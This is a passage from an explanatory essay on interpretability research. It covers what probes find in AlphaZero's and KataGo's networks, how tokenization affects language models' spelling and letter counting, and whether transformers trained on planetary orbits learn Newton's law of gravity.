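They repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints saved during a million training steps. The grid of scores shows where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable. The scores for the raw input and the untrained network serve as controls, since a probe that succeeds on the raw input shows that the network wasn't needed to make the concept readable, and one that succeeds on the untrained network shows that training wasn't needed. Many concepts scored low on both controls.

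Many of the scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly, mostly within the first ten layers. The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position passed 0.75. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network apparently looks ahead a little without the search.

In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility gained much weight only from about step 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled near those in chess manuals after 128,000 steps. Kramnik reached a similar view from the games before he saw these results. He judged that the network evaluated material crudely at step 16,000 and soundly at step 32,000, when it won all 100 games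 against the earlier version.

Probes mostly failed on several concepts that involve pawns, and some concepts were easier to read in early layers than in late ones. A longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), discusses why such scores are hard to interpret. A probe may score low because it can use only a few activations. If different activations signal a threatened queen on different squares, it will miss some of the threats. For a concept such as "threats", which combines facts with the weights Stockfish gives them, a low score may also mean that AlphaZero weights the same facts differently. In the twelve positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation most overestimated White's chances, Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network seems to take account of them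 directly.

High scores are also ambiguous, because the network may compute something that merely accompanies the concept in ordinary games. No value of *r*² marks the point where a concept becomes "represented". McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlations. It is hard to design an intervention that tests whether AlphaZero uses the concepts, because editing the position so that a queen is no longer under attack changes many other concepts as well, and editing the activations may produce a state that never occurs in play. The probes do show that training made many human concepts much easier to read from the network, although it had never been given a human game.

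### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

A probe can find only concepts for which somebody has already written a function. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from the activations instead. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search chose one line of play over another, and recorded the activations *z*⁺ along the chosen line and *z*⁻ along the rejected one. They looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step. Such a direction may represent a concept that is more present in the chosen line.

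Most candidate directions were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each candidate could be taught. They collected positions in which the direction separated good plans from bad ones, trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether it then chose better moves in the rest. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then tested for novelty, keeping a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of those remaining.

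Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They first solved a set unaided, next studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to retreat it a move later. The detour provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and that small weakness later justifies giving up White's queen. The numbers of puzzles for which each player found AlphaZero's move were:

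| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to rule this out, but the study didn't have one.

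The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain patterns from which even the best players can learn, but it is less clear what those patterns stand for. The researchers say that their descriptions may miss part of a concept, and that it is not obvious what its puzzles have in common. They have a vehicle, the direction *v*, and a set of examples, but they can describe the vehicle's content only roughly.

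### Rings of stones

A network can also lack something that ordinary players have. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level, has a weakness involving cyclic groups, in which connected stones form a closed ring. KataGo's evaluation of such a group's safety can be so wrong that it loses the whole ring, in positions that a human player would find easy to handle. The weakness persisted even when the search made ten million visits to positions for each move. One member of the research team learned to exploit it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

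A possible explanation is the way convolutional networks pass information along a chain. Suppose a network estimates a chain's safety by collecting evidence of liberties from stone to neighbouring stone. Each piece of evidence arrives once on an open chain, but on a ring it can travel all the way round and be counted again, which makes the group appear safer than it is. If rings are rare in self-play, training would seldom penalize the error. The seedling network had a similar fault, which showed only in the empty band between the two species. The explanation remains a conjecture about KataGo, and game results alone cannot confirm it.

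KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the resulting versions against newly trained opponents. One opponent won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits per move. After the developer added more positions, another opponent still won 56 percent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. These rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the extra training helped somewhat.

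The new opponents produced rings of other sizes, with different arrangements of stones inside them. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the differences inside the rings hardly affect the best way to play. They should not matter to a player who understands when a surrounded group is in danger, but KataGo handled some rings correctly and lost others. It therefore seems to have learned particular shapes but not the general concept. Alternatively, some layer may represent the danger and later layers may not use that information, which only tests on the activations could reveal.

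## Spelling: what a language model can tell about letters it never receives

AlphaGo Zero's network could work out liberties from the stones in its input. A language model usually can't work out a word's letters this way, because software converts the text into a list of numbers before the network receives it, and the letters can't be calculated from those numbers alone. Many models can still spell, so they must get information about letters some other way.

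### From letters to token numbers

The conversion is called tokenization, and it uses a fixed vocabulary that designers build before they train the model. In byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, a program starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges it into a new token, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats this thousands of times, so common words tend to become single tokens while rarer ones stay split into several. To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order.

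GPT-4's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*). Each token is numbered by its place in the vocabulary. Suppose these three are numbers 500, 700 and 15,000. The network uses each number to look up the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps 1,500 learned values stored as a row in a table. Everything the network computes about the word starts from these three vectors. The token numbers are only labels, and a model would learn just as well if its designers shuffled them before training. The number 15,000 doesn't indicate that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are Rs.

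"Strawberry" with a capital S begins with a different token, "Str", which has its own number and embedding. Rabe and colleagues found eleven versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, which differ in things like capitalization. The model has to learn the spelling of each version from its training text.

### Why the wrong answer looked like bad reasoning

In August 2024, Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reprinted a conversation in which ChatGPT said that "strawberry" has two Rs. The user spelled the word out and counted three. ChatGPT called this "a fun twist" and repeated that there were two.

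Many people took such answers as evidence about the systems' general abilities. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* quotes a satire in which an imaginary OpenAI employee asks, "if we can't count R's in strawberry, what's next?" Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* advises caution about any AI answer that involves counting. The inference is natural because a person reading the word sees all ten letters, so one who answers "two" is either careless or unable to count.

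To count the Rs in "strawberry", a model needs to have learned that "str" contains one R, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then it has to add 1 + 0 + 2. It may get the sum wrong because it lacks the information about the tokens, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. Tokenization could explain the first kind of failure. It explains the failure in the conversation above less well, since the user had typed out the letters and the model received them as input.

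### Letters in the embeddings

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether embeddings contain information about letters. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. The embeddings stayed fixed during training. Half of the tokens contained the letter, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. They kept forms of the same word, such as a singular and its plural, together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing a near-copy. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on random vectors.

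The control scored between 47 and 54 on F1, which penalizes both missed letters and false alarms. GPT-J's embeddings scored 93.7. That often-cited figure appears to be too high. Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the published scores match the results for the letter Z alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, since rare letters such as J, Q and Z scored above 93, while the vowels A, E, O and U scored only 83 to 86.

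Sato and Sasano repeated the test over all letters and corrected for token length. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an E than a three-letter one, so a probe can gain an advantage by detecting length alone.

| Model | Score published in 2022 (F1) | Accuracy over all letters (2026) | Accuracy with token lengths matched (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
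| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

The main finding, that embeddings contain a good deal of information about letters, still holds after the correction. The embeddings of the largest model tested contain the most. The probe did no better on frequent tokens than on rare ones, so spelling differs from the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied, where those mentioned more often tended to be represented in a more readable form.

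### How letters leave traces in the data

Kaushal and Mahowald proposed two ways a model could learn this information. One is through grammar. About 12 percent of English words contain a Y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, because so many end in "-ly". A model that learns which tokens behave like adverbs has learned something about which tokens contain a Y. To test how much grammar explains, they trained probes on grammatical categories instead of embeddings. The better version scored 61.2, against 49.7 for the control, so grammar accounts for only part of the result.

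A model can also learn about spelling because tokenizers split the same word in different ways. GPT's tokenizer splits "dictionary" into "d" and "ictionary", but with a space in front the word is a single token. The plural becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", and a misspelling is split differently again. A model predicts text better if it treats these sequences as related, and they are related by spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this with simple word vectors trained on a small body of text. When they split 5 percent of the words in a random alternative way, the probe's score rose from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50 percent it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely.

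Sato and Sasano found a less obvious way for a model to learn about letters by training a small GPT-style model on altered text. On ordinary text, the letter probe reached 66.7 percent. When they replaced every letter with a random one, which should have removed all regularities of spelling, the probe still reached 58.2 percent because of the tokenizer. If the tokenizer merges T with H before it merges A with T, it cuts the sequence A-T-H into "a" and "th", so a token ending in "at" seldom comes before one starting with "h". Where the tokenizer cuts depends on the letters, so a model that learns which tokens tend to follow others also learns a little about the letters in them. With a purpose-built tokenizer, the probe scored 62.4 percent, which dropped to 50.1 percent when they swapped the tokens at random and destroyed the pattern.

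English spelling adds more clues. When Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e", the probe scored at chance on blocks that begin a word and 80.3 percent on later blocks. Only some letters can plausibly follow "ent", but a block at the start of a word has no earlier block to narrow the possibilities. Meaning also helps a little, since words that share letters sometimes share a sense, as "slip", "slide" and "slope" do.

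### Spelling a token out

Spelling a token takes more than knowing which letters it contains. "Least", "steal", "stale" and "slate" have the same answers to all 26 of Kaushal and Mahowald's questions. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked the harder question of which letter is at each position.

They tested four open models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, on tokens of at least five letters. They first checked whether the models could spell by showing each one a few words with spaces between the letters and asking it to spell another. Llama 3 spelled 94.4 percent of its tokens correctly, and Amber, the weakest of the four, 58.9 percent. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time and the fifth more than 70 percent.

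Hiraoka and Inui then trained a separate probe for each of the first five positions to choose among 26 letters. They used three-layer networks because a linear probe could not extract the letters at all. Given only the embedding, the first-position probe identified the letter more than 80 percent of the time in three of the models. Accuracy fell at each later position, and the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' spelling accuracy widened. For Amber, even the first letter was hard for the probe to identify.

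These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The 2022 probes answered yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, while the 2025 probes had to pick one letter out of 26 and put it in the right place. Scores in the eighties on the easier task leave a lot unknown, because a probe that answered each of the 26 questions correctly 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 26 right for only about one token in a hundred. The models also differed, and Hiraoka and Inui left out short tokens, which Kaushal and Mahowald had found easier. An embedding can therefore indicate that "berry" contains an R without indicating where, or that there are two. Adding up yes-or-no answers for "str", "aw" and "berry" would give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, the famous wrong count of R's in "strawberry", although this doesn't show that ChatGPT arrived at it that way.

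In the weakest sense that Baker and colleagues distinguish, a token's embedding has all the information about its spelling, including the later letters, because every token has a different vector that identifies it. Later layers can use this vector to look up the spelling, which is stored in their own weights. A probe trained on some tokens and tested on others has no access to those stored spellings, so it succeeds only if the embeddings encode letters in a way that carries over from one token to another.

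Hiraoka and Inui's tests on later layers fit this account. They applied the probes to the activations just before the model produced each letter. Probe accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, which in Llama 3 is a little under halfway through the network. In three of the four models, this was also the layer where attention, the mechanism that passes information from one position in the text to another, drew most heavily on the token to be spelled. Near-perfect scores in the last layers are less informative, since the final activations determine the next letter and the probe is more or less reading the model's answer. There is better evidence that the model uses this information: when Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 units in Llama 3 that contributed most to a given letter position, accuracy dropped modestly for the first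 two positions and much more for later ones.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

Counting letters is a different task from spelling. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models that fail at counting. They gave open models with two to nine billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the next token as the answer, so the models could not spell out the word first. The right answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score 33 percent. Most models did little better than that, and some answered "1" nearly every time.

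Yet a linear probe could read the correct count from the activations at the word's last token, even when the model went on to give the wrong number. Its accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers. The probe did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count but suppress it in their last layers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes failures at counting repeated tokens to how information is routed inside the model.

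Datta and colleagues' claim that the count is decodable but mostly unused is better supported than their claim that the last layers suppress it. The evidence for suppression comes largely from translating each layer's activations into provisional answers, which shows the wrong answer gaining on the right one. But Datta and colleagues did this only for prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to be ahead by the end. The last layers may be overriding a correct result, or they may be producing a default answer because the count never reached them in a usable form.

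### Putting the letters back

If the missing letters are the problem, designers can supply them. Rabe and colleagues do this by adding the spelling to each embedding. A computer stores text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, and an English letter takes up one byte. For a token *t* with bytes *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, up to sixteen, the new embedding is

*e*(*t*) = ½ [ *u*(*t*) + (1/α) Σ *R*ᵢ *v*(*b*ᵢ) ].

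Here *u*(*t*) is the ordinary embedding and *v*(*b*ᵢ) is a learned vector for the byte *b*ᵢ. *R*ᵢ rotates that vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position *i*, and the constant α keeps the two parts at about the same size. The sum for "berry" includes the vector for the letter "r" twice, and the rotations give "least" and "steal" different sums even though they have the same letters.

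Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models with about 40 to 800 million parameters on the same text in the same order, giving spelling information to only one model in each pair. The models with spelling needed about 8 percent less computation to reach a given prediction error. At the largest size, spelling raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent at counting letters and from 10.3 to 16.2 percent at naming the letter in a given position. Neither of the largest models could reverse a single word. So a model can have every letter in its input and still get most counts wrong, though these models were tiny by current standards.

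Most general benchmarks also improved slightly. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the score rose from 67.6 to 71.6 percent. It is doubtful how much of this broader gain comes from spelling. In one control, Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. The correct spellings had lowered the prediction error from 2.912 to 2.897, and the random ones still lowered it to 2.901, about three quarters of the improvement.

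A more thorough remedy is to drop the tokens and feed the model bytes. "Strawberry" then becomes ten numbers instead of three, and "München" becomes eight, because "ü" takes two bytes. Longer sequences take more computation, and Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, says byte-level models remained "a research curiosity" partly because developers had to train them from scratch. Some newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes inside the network. The model in *From Bytes to Ideas* pools bytes into words, then pairs of words, then groups of up to four words.

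Ai2 and its partners instead converted existing models. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the resulting *Nature* study, reports that the conversion takes less than one percent of the usual training and largely preserves performance. It also reports that the converted models are substantially better at tasks such as spelling a word backwards. An earlier report, *Bolmo* (2025), describes models with one and seven billion parameters that are nearly as fast as ordinary ones.

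### Does the model know how the word is spelled?

Whether the input encoding contains a word's letters depends on the tokenizer. GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three numbers that contain no letters, while Bolmo receives all ten letters. A model with an ordinary tokenizer can add the letters to its own input by spelling the word out, since each letter then becomes a token that later steps can use. In 2026, Opper, an AI company, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, how many r's are in "strawberry". All four answered three, and Claude spelled the word out as part of its answer.

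A token's embedding contains part of its spelling. A probe can usually detect whether a given letter occurs in the token, and in several models it can identify the first letter, but it mostly cannot recover the full sequence. Later layers provide more of the spelling, and in Llama 3 they provide nearly all of it when the model is prompted to spell the token. In the small models that Datta and colleagues examined, however, a letter count that could be decoded from the model often had no effect on its answer.

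How well models answer questions about letters depends on the task. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on a very large set of such questions. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a given letter correctly 89.5 percent of the time but found the position of its first occurrence only 64.7 percent of the time. Position questions were harder when the letter sat inside a long token, which fits the finding that embeddings contain little information about letter order. The number of tokens in a word made almost no difference to counting accuracy, which fell more with longer words and higher counts. This doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of counting errors, because every word in the test had passed through a tokenizer.

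The models tested in CharBench are now well behind the best, and the evidence on newer ones is mostly anecdotal. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the Rs in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s…' test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 then found only two Rs in "cranberry", which has three. Rabe and colleagues suspect that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer to it is little evidence that a model can spell.

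A model can also spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode, running on a model older than GPT-6, spelled "seventeen" correctly but insisted that it has three Es, when it has four. Since the spelling was correct, the error came after it.

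## Planetary orbits: how the coding of positions changed what was learned

Tokenization can hide the size of a number just as it hides the letters of a word. If designers cut a line into bins and make each bin a token, the input contains no information about which bins are neighbours. This is part of a dispute about whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned anything about gravity.

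In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Both accounts predict orbits well, but Newton's also applies to tides, falling apples and spacecraft. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that Newton offered "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

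### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of each body at regular intervals. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. They turned each coordinate between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into one of 7,000 tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from all the earlier ones.

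The network had 109 million parameters, and its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*², the score McGrath and colleagues used for their chess probes, above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

Next, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points and scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. This scaling removes the effect of the masses, so the correct answer is an arrow that points at the Sun and whose length is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network predicted these arrows poorly. As a control, the researchers gave the true state of each system to a simple procedure that averages the forces at the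 two most similar labelled points, and it predicted the arrows well.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, without the scaling. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of the predictions. Each sample produced a different law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the star's mass. The same search on the control's predictions found *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² all five times.

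The network's predictions did not follow the inverse-square law, and symbolic regression found no simple alternative that held across the samples. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits, so these results are not evidence that the network computes cosines of cosines. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal rules of thumb.

### The inductive bias probe

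A network might handle force badly while still keeping track of the quantities that Newton's laws depend on. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. The probe checks whether this tendency fits a world model specified in advance. The world model consists of a set of states and a function φ that maps each input *x* to a state φ(*x*).

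In one of their simpler cases for the probe, a marker starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each input is a list of moves: left, right or stay. The lists "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end on square 1, so they have the same state, while "right, stay" ends on square 2. The researchers assign each square a 0 or a 1 at random, label each move list in a small set with the number on its final square, and fine-tune the network on this data set *D*. They record its prediction *m*_D(*x*) for each new list *x*, then start again from the original network with new random labels.

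If the network sorts lists by the square they end on, "right, left" and "stay, stay" should receive the same answer every time, whatever the labels. "Right, left" and "right, stay" should often receive different answers. Two scores measure this:

R-IB = probability that *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that *m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)

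R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Both are needed, because a network that outputs 1 for every input has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. On the five squares, the next move that a transformer rated most likely was always legal, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The researchers also applied the probe to the board game Othello.

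For orbits, a state consists of six numbers, which are the planet's position and velocity relative to the star (two numbers each) and the two masses. Two inputs almost never have exactly the same state, so the probe has to ask how similar the network's answers are. Vafa and colleagues define the extrapolative predictability of two inputs as

*Î*(*x*, *x*′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( *h*(*m*_D(*x*)), *m*_D(*x*′) ) ].

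Here E_D is an average over the data sets, ℓ measures error, and *h* is a simple function that may convert one prediction into the other. In the orbit test *h* left the prediction unchanged and ℓ was the squared difference, so *Î* is just minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. The researchers calculate the same quantity, *I*\*, for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. They then group pairs of inputs by their *I*\* and average *Î* within each group:

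IB(*s*₁, *s*₂) = E[ *Î*(*x*, *x*′) | *s*₁ ≤ *I*\*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *s*₂ ].

If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of these averages against *I*\* is a 45-degree line. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the answers were linear functions of the six numbers. The plot was far from that line. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

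This version of the test was partly unfair. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a much heavier star, so the positions give almost no information about the planet's mass, one of the six numbers. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this problem in a follow-up by training another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. They fine-tuned it on two labelled points from every trajectory they tested. The network still did poorly, and the law fitted to its force predictions was *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^r.

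### Seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure, starting with the input encoding. The token number *k* for a coordinate *x* is

*k* = ⌊(*x*/50 + 1) × 7,000/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A planet at *x* = 1.01 AU gives 3,570.7, so it falls in bin 3,570. At *x* = 1.02 AU the result is 3,571.4, which is bin 3,571. A point on the far side of the system, at *x* = −40 AU, falls in bin 700.

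The bin numbers 3,570 and 3,571 are only labels, like the token numbers for words. Each bin's embedding starts as 768 random values, so at first bin 3,570's embedding is no more similar to bin 3,571's than to bin 700's. The network has to learn which bins are neighbours from the way planets move through them.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the embeddings in the network released by Vafa and colleagues captured position by fitting a linear read-out to them. The *R*² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. Because the bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using the positions from the read-out, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

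To find out when a good map emerges, they trained small networks on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With *D* training tokens and a vocabulary of *V* bins, the results closely fitted

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^−1.15 × *V*^1.33.

Doubling the data multiplies the unexplained part, 1 − *R*², by 0.45, and doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. Keeping *R*² the same with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 100,000 tokens, the formula gives an *R*² of 0.9994 for 128 bins and 0.991 for 1,024. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

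This formula explains why finer bins make learning harder, but it doesn't explain the measured *R*² of 0.86. For 7,000 bins and the 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, it predicts that 1 − *R*² should be about one ten-millionth, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula using at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. When they trained with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens, they found that progress slowed sharply.

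Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", because a network that can't compute distances can't compute a force that depends on distance. That seems too strong, because the same network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have had better information about location than a linear read-out of the embeddings suggests. As with spelling, later layers can look up information that can't be read directly from the embeddings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a non-linear form.

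### Continuous coordinates and noisy histories

Coarser bins give a better map but less precise positions. Liu and colleagues avoided this tradeoff by giving the network the coordinates themselves, so that 1.01 and 1.02 are close from the start. Vafa and colleagues had already tried this and found that tokens worked better.

The likely reason is that errors build up. To predict a long path, a network uses each prediction as its next input, so a small mistake affects every later step. Tokens limit these errors because each prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions, while continuous coordinates have no such limit. Liu and colleagues trained a network on single planets with elliptical orbits, gave it 50 positions and had it predict the next 50. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

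They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the target exact. The quantity that training minimizes becomes

*L* = Σ ‖ *r*ᵢ₊₁ − *f*(*r*ᵢ + σεᵢ, …, *r*₀ + σε₀) ‖².

Here *r*ᵢ is the planet's position at step *i*, *f* is the network, each εᵢ is a random displacement and σ sets its size. The network is therefore trained to return to the right path from a slightly wrong history. A σ of 0.1 worked best on orbits whose semi-major axes (half the long diameter) ranged from 0.5 to 2. When Liu and colleagues chose the best noise level for continuous coordinates and the best number of bins for tokens, continuous coordinates gave more accurate paths at every size of training set. Without noise, tokens could still be more accurate on large training sets, which fits Vafa and colleagues' earlier results.

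### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

Repairing the coding did not produce a Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues found that this depended on the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. In Newton's mechanics two positions are enough, because

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Δ*t* is the time between positions and *a*ₜ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration at this distance is 1 and the time step is 0.2, so gravity pulls the planet 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

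A network that receives 100 positions has another option. It can work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. To tell the methods apart, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set was the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian set was the lengths of the ellipse's two semi-axes and a vector that describes its direction and elongation. For each quantity they took the best score from any layer:

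| Context length | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

In this experiment, the network became steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian as its context lengthened. It also predicted better, especially many steps ahead, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

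The probes show clearly that the context length changes which quantities a linear read-out can recover almost exactly. They are weaker evidence about which method each network uses, because they recover both sets of quantities from both networks with scores of about 0.9 or better. This is expected, because two positions determine the whole ellipse when the star's mass and the time step are fixed, as they were here. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, for instance by changing the direction that encodes the size of the ellipse and checking whether the predicted path changed to match.

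The score of 0.999 for force is also less of a discovery than it seems, because a network that sees only two positions has to add something very close to *a*ₜΔ*t*² to a straight line to predict accurately. Every planet in the data orbited a star of the same mass, so the "force" depended only on position, and the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass.

### What the coding explains and what the context explains

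The coding explains the poor map of positions in the embeddings and some of the difference in accuracy between tokens and continuous coordinates. It does not explain why the networks failed to learn forces, since networks with continuous coordinates and a long context still favoured ellipses. Networks learned forces when the context was shortened to two positions, but Liu and colleagues tested this only with continuous inputs, so it is unclear whether the same change would work with tokens.

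For the same reason, nobody has shown that the original network fits ellipses. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu says the network learned Kepler's laws, though he admits he "swept tokenization details under the rug". Liu and colleagues measured only the embeddings of the original network. The evidence for ellipses comes from other networks, which were trained on simpler data.

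A later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), kept both the 7,000 bins and the long context, and trained networks on 100,000 single-planet systems. When the coding was changed so that the network predicted how the planet moved relative to its star, instead of its absolute position, the mean squared error over 128 predicted steps fell from 1.08 to 0.20 AU². The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 1.08 is an average of three training runs that differed enormously. When the network instead kept the absolute coordinates but was trained to output the planet's angular momentum as well, the error fell to 0.14 AU². Tokens can therefore work better with more suitable coordinates, but a different training target can help just as much.

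Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned their networks on a few forces, much as Vafa and colleagues had done. They scored each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one, which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.34. A network with relative coordinates averaged 0.54, but it had also been trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change from one step to the next. In an illustrative test on the Earth's orbit, this extra training raised the cosine from 0.56 to 0.86, so much of the gain may come from the training rather than the coordinates. All these force results come from a single training run of each network.

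### Does the network know any physics?

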